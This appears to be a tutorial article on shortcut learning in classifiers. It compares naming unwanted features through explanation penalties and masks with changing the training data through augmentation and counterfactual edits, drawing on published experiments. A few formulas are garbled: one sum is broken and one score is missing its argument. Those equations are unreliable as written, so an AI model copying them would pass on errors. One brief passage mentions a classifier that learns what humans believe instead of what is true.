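# Specifying how a model should generalize by naming unwanted features or by adding data

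## Why training data can leave the intended rule open

A classifier is a program that sorts inputs into categories, and most modern classifiers learn to do this from examples that people have labelled. Training adjusts the model's internal numbers until its answers agree with the labels. The developers then test the model on examples they held back from the same source. If it does well, they usually assume it has learned what they meant to teach.

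A model that does well on its training data has often learned a rule other than the intended one. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) groups many such failures under the name "shortcut learning". A classifier may recognise cows well when they are standing on grass but fail when they are not. Another model detected pneumonia in chest X-rays from several hospitals but did surprisingly badly on scans from new ones. It had learned to recognise the hospital, for instance from a metal token on the scan, and to combine that with how common pneumonia was there. In both cases, the labels fitted more than one rule, and the model learned an unintended one.

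Developers can correct this by naming the unwanted feature, which means telling the training procedure in some form that the model must not use the grass or the metal token. They can also add or edit examples until the unwanted rule no longer fits. Which of these can work depends a good deal on how the data left the intended rule open, as a small made-up example shows.

### Two rules for the same thousand pictures

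Suppose a developer wants a model to tell waterbirds from landbirds and has 1,000 labelled pictures, 500 of each kind. In 95% of the pictures, the background matches the class, with waterbirds over water and landbirds in woods.

| | Water background | Land background |
|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 475 | 25 |
| Landbirds | 25 | 475 |

One rule, which we assume is always right, uses the shape of the bird. Another uses only the background, labeling any bird over water a waterbird and any bird on land a landbird. The background rule gets 950 pictures right, or 95%, which looks like a decent classifier. But all 50 of its mistakes fall in the same two cells of the table, because it mislabels every waterbird on land and every landbird over water.

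The bird's shape is a *core feature*, a property of the input that the intended rule uses. The background is a *spurious feature*, a property that correlates with the label in the training data but that the intended rule does not use. A *shortcut* is a learned rule that relies on a spurious feature and fails when that correlation no longer holds. A *group* is the set of examples that share a label and a value of the spurious feature, so each cell of the table is one group. *Worst-group accuracy* is accuracy on the group where the model does worst. The background rule has a worst-group accuracy of 0% and an average accuracy of 95%.

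The shape rule gets all 1,000 training pictures right, while the background rule gets 950. But a large network can also score 100% in training by using the background for the 950 easy pictures and memorising the 50 exceptions one by one. It then fails on new pictures of waterbirds in forests. Ordinary training, which only minimises average error on the training set (researchers call it empirical risk minimization, or ERM), does not specifically discourage this solution.

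Something very similar happens in practice. In *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019) built a real dataset on this pattern, also with a 95% match, and trained a standard image network on it. The network reached 100% training accuracy in every group, but on new pictures it scored 97.3% on average and 60.0% on its worst group. When they stopped training after a single pass through the data, which left little chance to memorise anything, it scored 93.8% on average and 6.7% on its worst group, close to what the pure background rule would get.

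The 50 exceptions are still very useful. If the developer counts each one 19 times, all four groups carry equal weight, and the background rule's accuracy drops to 50%, the same as chance, while the shape rule's stays at 100%. Methods that label the groups and reweight the data rely on this, but they also have to deal with memorisation, because a model that has memorised the exceptions fits them just as well when each counts 19 times.

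### When the match is perfect

Now raise the match to 100%. The training set holds 500 waterbirds over water and 500 landbirds on land, and two of the four groups are empty. Both rules get every picture right. For each picture xᵢ with label yᵢ,

shape(xᵢ) = background(xᵢ) = yᵢ

and so, whatever weights wᵢ the developer puts on the pictures,

Σ wᵢ · loss(shape(xᵢ), yᵢ) = Σ wᵢ · loss, yᵢ).

The two sums agree term by term. Reweighting the same pictures cannot separate the rules, because the only pictures that could do so are missing. Recording each picture's background does not help either, since that record would be a copy of the class label. Another 10,000 pictures from the same lakes and woods would not help, and neither would a held-out test set from those places.

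When several rules fit the training data, the one a network learns depends on things other than the labels, such as the network's design and which feature is easier to pick up. Geirhos and colleagues trained a small network to tell stars from moons in images where stars were always in the top right or bottom left and moons were in the other two corners. At least three rules fit these images, based on shape, location, or the number of white pixels (the moons were smaller). The network learned location, and its accuracy fell to chance once the shapes moved.

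Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez (2017), in *Right for the Right Reasons*, trained a network to sort five-by-five-pixel images into two classes. In one class, the four corner pixels shared a colour and the middle three pixels of the top row all had different colours. In the other class, neither was true, so either rule alone could separate the classes. The network learned the corner rule every time they restarted training. They then marked the corners as irrelevant and penalised the network for being sensitive to them. Once the penalty was strong enough, the network learned the top-row rule from the same images and labels.

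So the missing information has to come from outside the existing labelled pictures. A developer can add new examples, and a handful of waterbirds on land is enough to make the background rule wrong for some of the pictures. A person can also name a feature, which means stating that the model must not use or learn it. The statement can be a label, a sentence or a *mask*, which marks the irrelevant parts of each example. Arguably, a third option is to build the restriction into the network. Geirhos and colleagues point out that a convolutional network could not have taken the location shortcut, because it processes every part of an image in the same way. But a developer who picks a convolutional network for that reason has already named location as the problem. If the developer picked it for some other reason, it prevents the shortcut only by luck.

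Naming the intended feature can help when the training data leave the rule open. In *On Guiding Visual Attention with Language Specification*, Petryk, Dunlap and colleagues (2022) used pictures in which the type of bird always matched the background, and added only the knowledge that the task was about birds. A separate model trained on images and captions located whatever fitted a phrase like "a photo of a bird", and they steered the classifier towards that region. Worst-group accuracy improved by 15%. *Studying How to Efficiently and Effectively Guide Models with Explanations* (2023) reports steering one model to classify birds and another to classify land and water, using boxes drawn around the birds in a random 1% of the training pictures. The experimenters steered the first model towards the inside of the boxes and the second towards the outside. Because bird type and background matched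 perfectly, the two tasks had exactly the same training labels, and only the specified region distinguished them.

This also shows that whether a feature is "spurious" depends on what people want, not on anything in the pictures. Someone sorting holiday photographs by landscape would want the background rule and would call the bird a distraction.

The second common term for this is "underspecification", from D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*. A training pipeline is underspecified when it could return many different models that do equally well on held-out data. Their simplest example is an epidemic. Early on, infections grow at a rate of β − 1/D, where β is how fast the disease spreads and D is how long a person stays infectious. Early case counts determine only that difference, so they can't distinguish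 a β of 0.5 with a D of 5 days from a β of 0.4 with a D of 10, since both give 0.3 a day. In their simulations, parameter pairs that fitted the early data equally well predicted peaks orders of magnitude apart. They also trained 50 copies of a standard image classifier that differed only in the random seed, and all 50 had nearly the same accuracy, about 75.9%. They found that such arbitrary choices changed behaviour on harder tests in several kinds of model, including this one.

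D'Amour and colleagues distinguish underspecification from what they call structural failure, where the unwanted feature really does improve the score. In the bird example, if fog hid the bird's shape in one picture out of ten, the shape rule might score only 90%. If the background matched the type of bird in 95% of pictures, the background rule would score higher, and using it would be correct by the standard of ordinary training. If every bird were clearly visible and the background always matched, both rules would score perfectly, so the data would favor neither. A developer who wants the shape rule is therefore working against the training objective in the foggy case, but only has to specify which rule to use in the clear one.

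### The goal, written as an invariance

People who name features and people who change data mostly want the same thing: the output should stay the same when the spurious part of the input changes and the core part does not. Veitch, D'Amour and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations*, write this down precisely. Let Z stand for the information that should not matter, here the background, and let X(z) be the input as it would have been with Z set to z and everything else left alone. A model f is invariant to Z if

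f(X(z)) = f(X(z′)) for all values z and z′.

In the example, the condition is that a puffin gets the same answer over the sea and in a bamboo forest. One method meant to achieve this is an explanation penalty, which names the unwanted features by masking them and punishes a model in training when its explanation gives weight to the masked parts. Another is data augmentation, which adds altered copies of the examples to the training data. The model must also get the labels right, because a model that answers "waterbird" to everything would satisfy the condition too.

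Invariance is hard to check directly because ordinary datasets do not contain the same photograph with two backgrounds. Veitch and colleagues therefore derive a weaker condition that developers can test on ordinary data. Its form depends on what causes what. Where the label shapes the input, as the kind of bird shapes the picture, an invariant model's output must be statistically independent of Z among examples with the same label. When background and label match in 95% of examples, the background rule fails this test because it gives one answer for waterbirds over water and another for waterbirds on land. At 100%, there are no waterbirds on land to compare, so the rule passes even though it still depends on the background.

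Shortcuts still have no agreed formal definition, as Li, Gai and Zhang (2026) note in *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective*, where they propose one. They define a "shortcut feature" as, roughly, a feature on which a particular model wrongly relies more than on some other feature. They measure this on pairs of inputs where the two features conflict. If the features are a bird's background and its shape, the pairs for background show the same kind of bird on different backgrounds, and the pairs for shape show different kinds of bird on the same background. Each set of pairs gets a score S, the share of pairs to which the model gives matching answers minus the share with matching true labels.

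For the background rule, S is 0 − 1 = −1 and S(shape) is 1 − 0 = 1. The shortcut bias is half the difference, (S(shape) − S) / 2, which is 1, the maximum. For the shape rule, both scores are 0, and so is the bias. The perfectly matched training set has no conflicting pairs, so nobody could compute the bias from it.

This definition of a shortcut feature is probably broader than what most people mean by the term. Li and colleagues prove that if a core feature exists, any model with accuracy strictly between 0 and 100% has some shortcut feature relative to it. Even a classifier that misclassifies only a few blurred photographs would have one.

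### The standard test sets

Three image datasets recur in this literature, each with a spurious feature that the researchers know in advance.

Sagawa and colleagues built the Waterbirds dataset by cutting birds out of one photograph collection and pasting them onto oceans, lakes and forests from another. Only 56 of the 4,795 training pictures show waterbirds on land, while in the test set each kind of bird appears equally often on land and water. Later researchers have changed how often birds match their backgrounds in training. Petryk and colleagues used 95% and 100%, and Tsoy and Konstantinov (2025), in *On Measuring Localization of Shortcuts in Deep Networks*, mixed clean and skewed pictures in two other proportions. A Waterbirds score therefore means little unless the match rate is also reported.

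The skin images from the International Skin Imaging Collaboration (ISIC) contain a spurious feature that arose by accident. Rieger, Singh and colleagues (2019), in *Interpretations are Useful*, used 21,654 of these images, 19,372 benign and 2,282 malignant. About half of the benign images contain a coloured patch and none of the malignant ones do, so a model can learn that a patch means "benign". Heo, Piratla and colleagues (2023), in *Use Perturbations when Learning from Explanations*, found that a model with ordinary training had 96.5% accuracy on benign images with a patch, 55.9% on benign images without one and 79.6% on cancers. Because the data include no cancers with a patch, the worst-group figure leaves out the group that would matter most to a patient, and reweighting the data cannot add it.

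Decoy MNIST adds a giveaway to MNIST, a classic set of small images of handwritten digits. In the original version, by Ross and colleagues, each image has a 4×4-pixel grey square in a random corner. In training, the square's shade is 255 − 25y for digit y, from 255 for a 0 to 30 for a 9. In the test set, the shade is random. Their network scored 96% on plain MNIST and 55% on Decoy MNIST.

The name now covers several datasets. *Regularizing Explanations in Bayesian Convolutional Neural Networks* (2021) describes one with squares in all four corners. Heo and colleagues made the decoy as large as the digit image, randomly swapped the two, and made the decoy in each test image indicate a wrong digit.

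| Version | Decoy | Test accuracy with ordinary training |
|---|---|---|
| Ross and colleagues | One grey square in a random corner | 55% |
| Rieger and colleagues | One grey patch in a random corner | 60.1% |
| *Regularizing Explanations in Bayesian Convolutional Neural Networks* | Squares in all four corners | 72.5% |
| Heo and colleagues | Half the image, position swapped at random | 15.1% |

Scores after correction differ even more. Rieger and colleagues report 97.2% for their explanation penalty on their version of Decoy MNIST. Heo and colleagues ran the same method on their version and got 14.5%, slightly below the score from ordinary training. They had made the dataset harder because every method did about equally well on the earlier one, and they attribute the gap mainly to the much larger decoy. Decoy MNIST scores from different papers are therefore not comparable, even when the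 method has the same name.

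## The case for naming the unwanted feature

The case for naming unwanted features starts from the fact that people often know something is irrelevant well before they could write down the right rule. Someone looking at the perfectly matched bird pictures can usually say at once that the background should not count, even if they cannot tell a waterbird from a landbird. Class labels give them no way to express that knowledge.

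Ross and colleagues motivate their method with a model meant to predict which pneumonia patients would return to hospital. It learned that asthma lowered the risk, because the asthma patients in the data had received better care. Doctors know that asthma makes pneumonia more dangerous, but correcting the model with data would require records of asthma patients who had received only ordinary care, and no hospital should withhold better care to create them.

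A case from plant science shows how little the person needs to know. *Making deep neural networks right for the right scientific reasons* (Schramowski, Stammer and colleagues, 2020) describes a network trained to tell healthy discs of sugar beet leaf from discs infected with a fungus. The images were hyperspectral, recording many more wavelengths than a photograph. The network scored 99%, which looked suspicious for a hard task. Heat maps of its decisions showed that it recognised infected samples by the agar gel under the leaf, which reflected light differently in the two classes.

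A plant biologist looked at the maps and decided that the background was always a wrong reason for a prediction, so the team masked everything outside the leaf. The biologist could not have supplied the right rule instead, because only about half of the infected samples had visible symptoms. The team notes that even an expert cannot be certain what a valid explanation would be early in the disease.

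The network's accuracy fell from 99% to 95% after it was retrained with an explanation penalty. But the gel in the test images contained the same clue to the answer, and the team had no images without it, so they replaced the background with average values. With one way of filling in the background, the retrained network scored 87% and the original 81%. With another, the retrained network scored 82% and the original 50%, which is chance. A second network, trained on ordinary colour images, never fully stopped using the background even with the penalty.

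### From marking the evidence to ruling it out

Asking people for reasons as well as labels is older than deep learning, and at first researchers asked for the right reasons. In *Using “Annotator Rationales” to Improve Machine Learning for Text Categorization* (Zaidan, Eisner and Piatko, 2007), a program had to sort film reviews into positive and negative. An annotator highlighted about eight or nine phrases per review, called rationales, that would persuade someone to see the film or avoid it.

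For each highlighted phrase, they made a copy of the review with that phrase deleted. The classifier gave every review x a score w·x, where w is a list of word weights, and a higher score meant a more positive review. If v is the copy of a positive review with one phrase missing, they required

w·x − w·v ≥ µ

for some margin µ. In other words, the classifier had to be less sure of its answer once the evidence was gone. With 1,600 training reviews, accuracy rose from 88.5% to 92.2%, and highlighting only half of the reviews still gave 91.7%. Most annotators needed about twice as long per review as they did for a label alone. In a follow-up, Zaidan and Eisner (2008), in *Modeling Annotators*, treated the highlighting itself as evidence, with a statistical model of how an annotator who knows the right weights would choose phrases.

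Rationales clearly helped, but they didn't fully capture the right rule. When Zaidan and colleagues trained a classifier on the highlighted phrases alone, it did worse than one trained on everything except those phrases, so a developer who treated the other text as irrelevant would have discarded a lot of useful evidence. The annotators also differed in how much they marked, from about 5 phrases per review to about 11. Most phrases had some support from a second annotator, but in four cases two annotators marked overlapping text as evidence for opposite verdicts.

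Friedrich, Stammer and colleagues (2022) argue in *A Typology for Exploring the Mitigation of Shortcut Behavior* that it is generally harder to know the right reason for a prediction than a wrong one. The relevant part of an image is usually much smaller than the irrelevant part, so it is harder to mark accurately. They add that rewarding a model for using the right region may not stop it from using the wrong one as well. For example, a bird classifier could use both the bird and the lake in the image.

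This seems right for grey squares and agar gel, but Friedrich and colleagues offer it as an intuition and did not measure it. Zaidan and colleagues did not ask anyone to mark irrelevant text, so it's unclear whether their annotators would have agreed any better on which text was irrelevant.

### How the penalty works

*Right for the Right Reasons*, the 2017 paper by Ross and colleagues, asked people to mark what should not matter rather than what should. The developer fills in a table A, with a row for each training example and a column for each input value, such as a pixel. An entry of 1 means that the value should be irrelevant for that example, and all other entries are 0. Because each example has its own row, the developer can mark a grey square even if it appears in a different corner of each image. The developer can also leave most examples unmarked.

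To measure how much the model relies on each pixel, Ross and colleagues used the *input gradient*, which gives, for each input value, how fast the model's output changes when that value changes slightly. On Decoy MNIST, computing one explanation this way took about 45 millionths of a second, while LIME, a popular method that alters an input many times and records the output, took about 1.5 seconds. The difference matters when every example requires a new explanation at every training step.

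The loss, the quantity that training tries to make small, is the sum of three terms:

Right answers: −Σₙ Σₖ yₙₖ · log ŷₙₖ

Right reasons: λ₁ · Σₙ Σⱼ (Aₙⱼ · ∂/∂xₙⱼ Σₖ log ŷₙₖ)²

Small weights: λ₂ · Σᵢ θᵢ²

Here n indexes the examples, k the classes and j the input values. The label yₙₖ is 1 for the correct class and 0 for the others, ŷₙₖ is the probability the model gives class k, and the θᵢ are the model's weights. λ₁ and λ₂ scale the second and third terms.

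The first term is the ordinary loss, which grows as the model gives less probability to the correct class. The second term takes the gradient of the summed log probabilities at every marked position, squares it and adds up the results. The summed log probabilities are highest when the model is completely undecided between the classes, so this term penalizes the model when a marked pixel makes it more or less certain. The third term is a standard penalty that keeps the weights small. If A contains only zeros, the second term vanishes and ordinary training remains.

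The bird pictures show why this can work when the correlation is perfect. Suppose each picture comes down to two numbers, one for shape and one for background, each +1 for water and −1 for land. A simple model multiplies them by weights u and v, adds the results, and converts the total into a probability p that the bird is a waterbird. If the developer marks the background, the second term for one picture is (1 − 2p)² · v², before multiplying by λ₁. Since the two numbers always match, these three models give identical answers on the training set:

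| Model | u (shape) | v (scene) | Right answers | Right reasons, before λ₁ | Small weights, before λ₂ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Background only | 0 | 4 | 0.018 | 14.9 | 16 |
| Both equally | 2 | 2 | 0.018 | 3.7 | 8 |
| Shape only | 4 | 0 | 0.018 | 0 | 16 |

The first term is the same for all three models, and the third term, if anything, favours the model that uses both features. Only the second term favours the shape rule, and it does so without any pictures of waterbirds on land. The gradient fully describes this tiny model's behaviour, but in a deep network it describes only the behaviour very close to each example.

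Ross and colleagues could instead have rewarded large gradients in the relevant places. They didn't, partly because a good model should often have small gradients there. If a picture clearly shows a duck, slightly changing one pixel of the bill should make almost no difference. They also couldn't know in advance how large a relevant gradient should be, whereas an irrelevant pixel's gradient should be zero.

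They also preferred a penalty to deleting the marked pixels, because people's marks may be imprecise and a penalty lets the model keep using a pixel that turns out to matter. However, a mask can't specify the direction of a feature's effect. It could stop asthma from counting in a patient's favour, but it couldn't make asthma count against the patient, as it should. Ross and colleagues list penalties that specify a direction as future work.

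λ₁ is hard to choose because developers normally pick such settings by accuracy on held-out data, and here those data contain the same shortcut as the training data. Ross and colleagues recommend raising λ₁ until the first two terms are about the same size. In their tests, being off by a factor of ten made little difference, but with a far larger λ₁ the network stopped learning the labels and its predictions were random.

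### What happened in the experiments

With the toy colour images, Ross and colleagues had to mark about 1,000 training images, or 5% of the dataset, to move the network from the corner rule to the top-row rule. When they put marked images into every batch (the small set of images that a network processes at each step), 50 were enough. Over a wide range of intermediate settings, the network learned a mixture of the two rules. A developer who marks too few images may therefore end up with a model that still relies on the unwanted feature, though somewhat less.

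When training data were scarce, penalising the corners also made the network less accurate than it was without the penalty. Ross and colleagues suspect that the remaining rule was harder to learn, since four corners can match in only 4 ways, while three top pixels can all differ in 24. When they marked everything except the corners, so that the network only had to find the corner rule, it reached 95% accuracy with fewer than 100 examples, compared with almost 10,000 without marks. So people who know where the right evidence is can greatly reduce the data needed by specifying it.

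Without the penalty, the network scored 99.6% in training on Decoy MNIST and 55% in the test. Marking and penalising the squares raised its test accuracy to 96%, the same as on plain MNIST.

Ross and colleagues also built a dataset by joining four measurements of iris flowers to 30 measurements of breast tumours, so that the type of flower matched the type of tumour. A network trained on this data scored 92% on average, but only 81% once they removed the flower measurements from the test set. A network trained with the flower columns marked as unwanted scored almost exactly the same with and without them.

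In all of these experiments, the researchers had planted the feature themselves and knew exactly where it was. Ghitu, Wicker and Piratla (2025) tested the penalty on a wider range of data in *Model Guidance via Robust Feature Attribution*, including film reviews with a planted decoy (Decoy IMDB) and the ISIC skin images. Because a gradient at a single point can be misleading, they also tried their own variants, which penalise the largest gradient they could find near each example. Each cell gives average accuracy across groups, then worst-group accuracy.

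| Dataset | Ordinary training | Penalty of Ross and colleagues | Best variant of Ghitu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decoy MNIST | 63.9% / 22.4% | 92.2% / 85.4% | 97.0% / 94.7% |
| Decoy IMDB | 50.0% / 0.1% | 71.4% / 64.7% | 86.8% / 83.0% |
| ISIC | 82.0% / 51.7% | 72.5% / 63.0% | 87.3% / 78.2% |

The original penalty raised worst-group accuracy on all three datasets, but on the skin images it lowered average accuracy by almost ten points. Ghitu and colleagues found that the network trained with the penalty on those images had become insensitive to the relevant parts of the image as well as the irrelevant ones. Their variants avoided the loss in accuracy, and the researchers report that masks on 20% of the training examples can be enough.

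### When the missing examples are hard to get

A mask only marks where the unwanted feature is. Changing the data takes more work, because someone has to find or make examples that break the correlation. Ross and colleagues point out that methods based on altered inputs need rules for altering them, and that these rules differ between fields. A grey square is easy to randomise, but putting a duck in a forest means cutting out the duck, filling in what was behind it and matching the light, or the model may learn to rely on traces of the edit.

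When training images are easy to edit, the penalty seems to have no particular advantage in accuracy over adding data. Schramowski and colleagues added decoy squares to small pictures of clothing and compared the two approaches. Without correction, the network scored 48% on the test set. Adding one copy of each training image with a randomised square raised this to 82%, and adding three copies raised it to 85%, the same as the penalty.

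They also used the penalty on photographs with an unwanted feature that nobody had planted, a source tag in the bottom left corner that appeared only on pictures of horses. After they marked the tag and retrained, the heat maps no longer highlighted it. Test accuracy fell from 78% to 73%. This drop is hard to interpret, because a model should lose some accuracy when it stops using a cue that works on the test pictures.

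An early argument for naming the unwanted feature was that it made training faster. In *Tangent Prop*, from the early 1990s, Simard, Victorri and colleagues penalised a network if its output changed when an image was slightly rotated or shifted. They described this as "a powerful language for specifying what generalizations we wish the network to perform". They compared it with adding distorted copies on a toy problem, learning a curve with three flat stretches. Training gave stable results after 1,300 passes through the data when they specified that the curve was flat at three points, and after 8,000 passes when they instead added extra points along each stretch. They explain that distorted copies are so similar to the originals that each one adds very little information. The network had only 20 hidden units, so the exact speed-up probably means little today. Their method also requires more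 from the developer than a mask does, because the developer has to specify how a small rotation changes each image.

Sometimes nobody can supply the missing examples. *Discriminating behaviorally identical classifiers*, an essay on the AI Alignment Forum, considers two classifiers of factual statements. One picks out true statements, and the other picks out statements that smart humans believe. They disagree only where humans can't reliably check the answer, so nobody can correctly label the examples that would tell them apart. The only way to distinguish them is to look at how each reaches its answers. This is probably the best argument for naming, but the essay also raises a serious problem with it. Someone who looked inside the second classifier would have to recognise that a feature means "true according to smart humans" and not "true", which could be as hard as the original problem.

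### Letting an expert choose between models

The penalty requires somebody to know what to mark. For cases where nobody does, Ross and colleagues proposed a procedure called "find another explanation". The developer trains a first model with no marks and computes its gradients on the whole training set. In each example, they mark every input value whose gradient is at least two thirds as large as the largest in that example, which usually picks out 2–5% of the values. They train a second model with a penalty on those positions, mark the positions of its largest gradients too, train a third, and so on until accuracy drops or the explanations stop changing. An expert then looks at the models, which are accurate for different reasons, and picks the one with the best reasons.

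In a conference talk on the method, Ross and colleagues described training as a search for low points in a landscape of errors. A model that should tell huskies from wolves easily settles in a nearby low point, where it only detects snow, and never reaches the deeper one where it compares faces. Each new round of marks pushes the next model out of the low points that earlier models found.

On the toy colour data, the first model used the corners and the second used the top row. The third had nothing left to use and did no better than guessing. On Decoy MNIST, one extra round recovered the accuracy on plain MNIST, even though nobody had marked the squares. However, some of the last models in the series began using the squares again. On the flower and tumour data, later models relied less on the flower features and did better on the test set that lacked them. On a set of newsgroup posts about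 atheism and Christianity, the words that mattered changed from model to model and test accuracy was unstable.

Here the expert has to recognise a bad reason, which is much easier than predicting one. But they have to understand the explanations, and Ross and colleagues concede that this is difficult when single input values, such as pixels, mean little on their own.

### A tool for marking images

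Other researchers have the expert give feedback during training. In *Why Should I Trust Interactive Learners?* (2018), the model repeatedly shows a person an example, its prediction, and an explanation. If the prediction is wrong, the person just gives the correct label. If the prediction is right but the explanation is wrong, they mark the parts of the example the model should not have used. Explanations can be arbitrarily bad early in training, so the paper suggests waiting a few rounds before showing them.

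Chen, Wang and colleagues (2022) built *Robustar*, a program for doing this with images. The user loads a trained classifier and some test pictures, preferably collected elsewhere so that they don't share the shortcut. When the classifier gets a test picture wrong, the program estimates which training pictures contributed most to the mistake and lists them for inspection. It also shows which parts of each picture the model focuses on. The user then brushes out the unwanted pixels, or lets a separate model select the whole background. Chen and colleagues found that this saved a lot of effort on ordinary photographs but not always on X-rays.

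Robustar's users only brush out the unwanted pixels, and the program turns those marks into new training data rather than a gradient penalty. It fills the marked pixels with random noise and trains the classifier to give the same output for the original picture and the noisy copy.

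## The case for changing the data

A developer can add new pictures instead of marking unwanted pixels. The main argument for this is that examples act on the model's answers, which are what the developer cares about. A penalty acts on an explanation of those answers, so it can only work as well as the explanation does.

The small bird model, with weights u for shape and v for background, shows the difference. On pictures where shape and background matched perfectly, its ordinary loss was 0.018 whichever feature it used. Suppose the developer adds a copy of every picture with the same bird and label but the other background.

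| Model | u (shape) | v | Loss on originals | Loss on copies | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Background only | 0 | 4 | 0.018 | 4.018 | 2.018 |
| Both equally | 2 | 2 | 0.018 | 0.693 | 0.356 |
| Shape only | 4 | 0 | 0.018 | 0.018 | 0.018 |

The ordinary loss now favours the shape rule, so the developer doesn't need to add a penalty or choose a value for λ₁. The copies would discourage the background rule in any model that learns from labelled examples, including models trained without gradients, such as decision trees.

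Explanations can also be wrong. *Finding and Fixing Spurious Patterns with Explanations* (Plumb, Ribeiro and Talwalkar, 2021) describes a classifier that detected a tennis racket in a photograph of a person and a racket. When the person was removed, it no longer detected the racket, and when only the racket was removed, it still detected one. Yet a heat map of its decision on the original photograph might lead someone to think it was ignoring the person.

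Examples can also convey distinctions that people can't put into words. Most people can write a sarcastic review, for instance, even though few could write down a general rule for recognising sarcasm. Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton (2019), in *Learning the Difference that Makes a Difference with Counterfactually-Augmented Data*, asked people to rewrite film reviews so that praise became criticism and vice versa. One editor did this partly by putting "deep" and "realistic" in quotation marks, which made the review sarcastic. A mask couldn't convey this distinction, because neither word is irrelevant.

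### How much someone has to know first

Developers still need to know something about the problem to fix it by changing the data, and how much depends on the kind of change. Generic augmentation, such as flipping or cropping every picture, requires no knowledge of the shortcut, but it does little to stop the model from using it, because a flipped picture of a duck on a lake still shows the lake.

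Targeted augmentation randomises one chosen feature and leaves the rest unchanged. To put birds on random backgrounds, someone has to decide that the background shouldn't matter and usually has to outline each bird. A mask contains the same information. Both methods require the developer to name the feature, and they differ mainly in how the model receives that information.

An editor who writes a counterfactual example by turning a positive review into a negative one has to know what would make that review negative, but not which shortcut a model might take. This is an advantage over naming unwanted features, because the edits can break correlations that nobody has noticed.

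### Randomising one feature and keeping the rest

Gao, Sagawa and colleagues (2023), in *Out-of-Domain Robustness via Targeted Augmentations*, studied models that must work in new places, such as a wild animal classifier used on cameras that were not in its training data. Each camera stays in one spot, so its pictures share nearly the same background. Some background details, such as whether there are two trees or three, are useless for identifying animals, but the background also shows the habitat, which is useful everywhere. A blurred animal in a Guatemalan forest is very unlikely to be an African elephant.

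They analysed this with a linear model. Each camera has some useful background features and some spurious ones, all drawn at random. Across all possible cameras, the spurious features are unrelated to the animal. But each camera has one fixed combination of features. With only a few training cameras, a model can therefore use the spurious features to identify the camera and predict which animals are likely to appear, even if it is trained on unlimited pictures from each one.

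The theory measures how much worse a model does on new cameras than the best possible linear model. Let D be the number of training cameras and p the number of background features of both kinds. Let τ² be the variance between cameras, γ² the ratio of τ² to the variance within one camera, and β the weights of the useful background features. The results all contain the quantity

K = τ²γ²‖β‖² / (1 + γ²)

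which is the cost of ignoring the background altogether. In their simulations, Gao and colleagues used 5 useful features, 500 spurious ones and γ² = 10. For 200 cameras, their formulas then give the values in the last column.

| Training | Extra error on new cameras | With 200 cameras |
|---|---|---|
| No augmentation, or generic augmentation | At least K(1 − D/p) | At least 0.60K |
| Randomising everything that differs between cameras | K | K |
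| Randomising only the spurious features | Shrinks roughly as (log D)/D | At most 0.06K |

Generic augmentation does no better than no augmentation here because the theory assumes unlimited pictures from each camera. It helped in simulations with few pictures because it stopped the model from memorising individual examples. Randomising the whole background has a disadvantage that doesn't shrink as cameras are added, because it also removes information about the habitat.

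The researchers then tried targeted augmentation on three real datasets. For the camera pictures, they cut out each animal and pasted it onto backgrounds from cameras that had also recorded that species. For tumour slides from different hospitals, they varied the colour of the stain. For birdsong recordings, they pasted calls onto other recordings from the same region. They measured accuracy on the slides and macro F1, which weights rare and common species equally, on the other two datasets.

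| Dataset | Randomised | Kept | Best other method | Targeted augmentation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Camera pictures (iWildCam) | Details of the background | Habitat | 33.3% | 36.5% |
| Tumour slides (Camelyon17) | Stain colour | Signs of the cancer's stage | 75.3% | 90.5% |
| Birdsong (BirdCalls) | Background noise, recording level | Sounds of the region | 31.8% | 37.8% |

Pasting animals onto any background at all gave a camera score of 34.7%, better than the 30.2% without augmentation but worse than the 36.5% with the habitat kept. For birdsong, ignoring the region lowered the score from 37.8% to 33.7%. Being able to keep the useful part of the background is probably the clearest advantage of changing the data over masking it. The habitat and the useless details occupy the same pixels, so a mask over the background would remove both.

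The gains were smaller when Gao and colleagues started with a stronger model: CLIP, a large model already trained on images and captions. Targeted augmentation raised its score from 96.0% to 97.1% on slides from new hospitals and from 43.5% to 45.5% on the camera pictures.

### Reviews and sentence pairs rewritten by people

Kaushik and colleagues asked crowd workers to edit about 2,500 IMDb film reviews so that the opposite verdict applied, while keeping the text coherent and making no unnecessary changes. Two workers edited each review, and the researchers kept one version at random. By a standard measure, the positions the two workers changed overlapped by only about a quarter, so there was rarely a single obvious set of words to mark.

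The researchers then trained several models on original reviews, edited reviews, or both. The models included a support vector machine (SVM), which here adds up a weight for each word, and BERT, a language model already trained on a large amount of text. Each cell gives accuracy on original test reviews, then on edited ones.

| Training reviews | SVM | BERT |
|---|---|---|
| 1,707 original | 80.0% / 51.0% | 87.4% / 82.2% |
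| 1,707 edited | 58.3% / 91.2% | 80.4% / 90.8% |
| Both sets together | 83.7% / 87.3% | 88.5% / 95.1% |
| About 3,400 original | 85.1% / 54.3% | 90.2% / 86.1% |

The SVM trained only on the original reviews did no better than chance on reviews edited to reverse their sentiment. It had learned, for example, that "horror" was a sign of a bad review and "romantic" a sign of a good one. Editors had no reason to change these words, since they describe a film's genre rather than the reviewer's opinion. With the edited reviews added to the training data, each horror review appeared once with a negative label and once with a positive one, so "horror" stopped predicting the label without anyone first having to notice the problem.

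The edited data also helped on other kinds of text. Kaushik and colleagues tested five models on Amazon reviews, tweets and Yelp reviews, comparing the mixed training set with an equal number of original reviews. The mixed set did better in 14 of the 15 comparisons. BERT's accuracy rose from 80.0% to 85.1% on Amazon, from 79.3% to 82.9% on Twitter and from 85.3% to 89.4% on Yelp, but its accuracy on ordinary film reviews was slightly lower, at 88.5% instead of 90.2%.

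One worry is that edited text reads differently. BERT distinguished edited reviews from original ones 77.3% of the time. Knowing that a review was edited doesn't reveal whether it is positive, because both sets are half positive and half negative. But a model could in principle learn one rule for original reviews and another for edited ones, and keep using "horror" as a cue in both.

The second task was natural language inference, in which a model reads two sentences, a premise and a hypothesis, and decides whether the hypothesis follows from the premise, contradicts it or does neither. The standard dataset, SNLI, has a well-known flaw. A model that saw only the hypotheses got 69% right, about twice what guessing would give, so their wording must contain clues to the answer.

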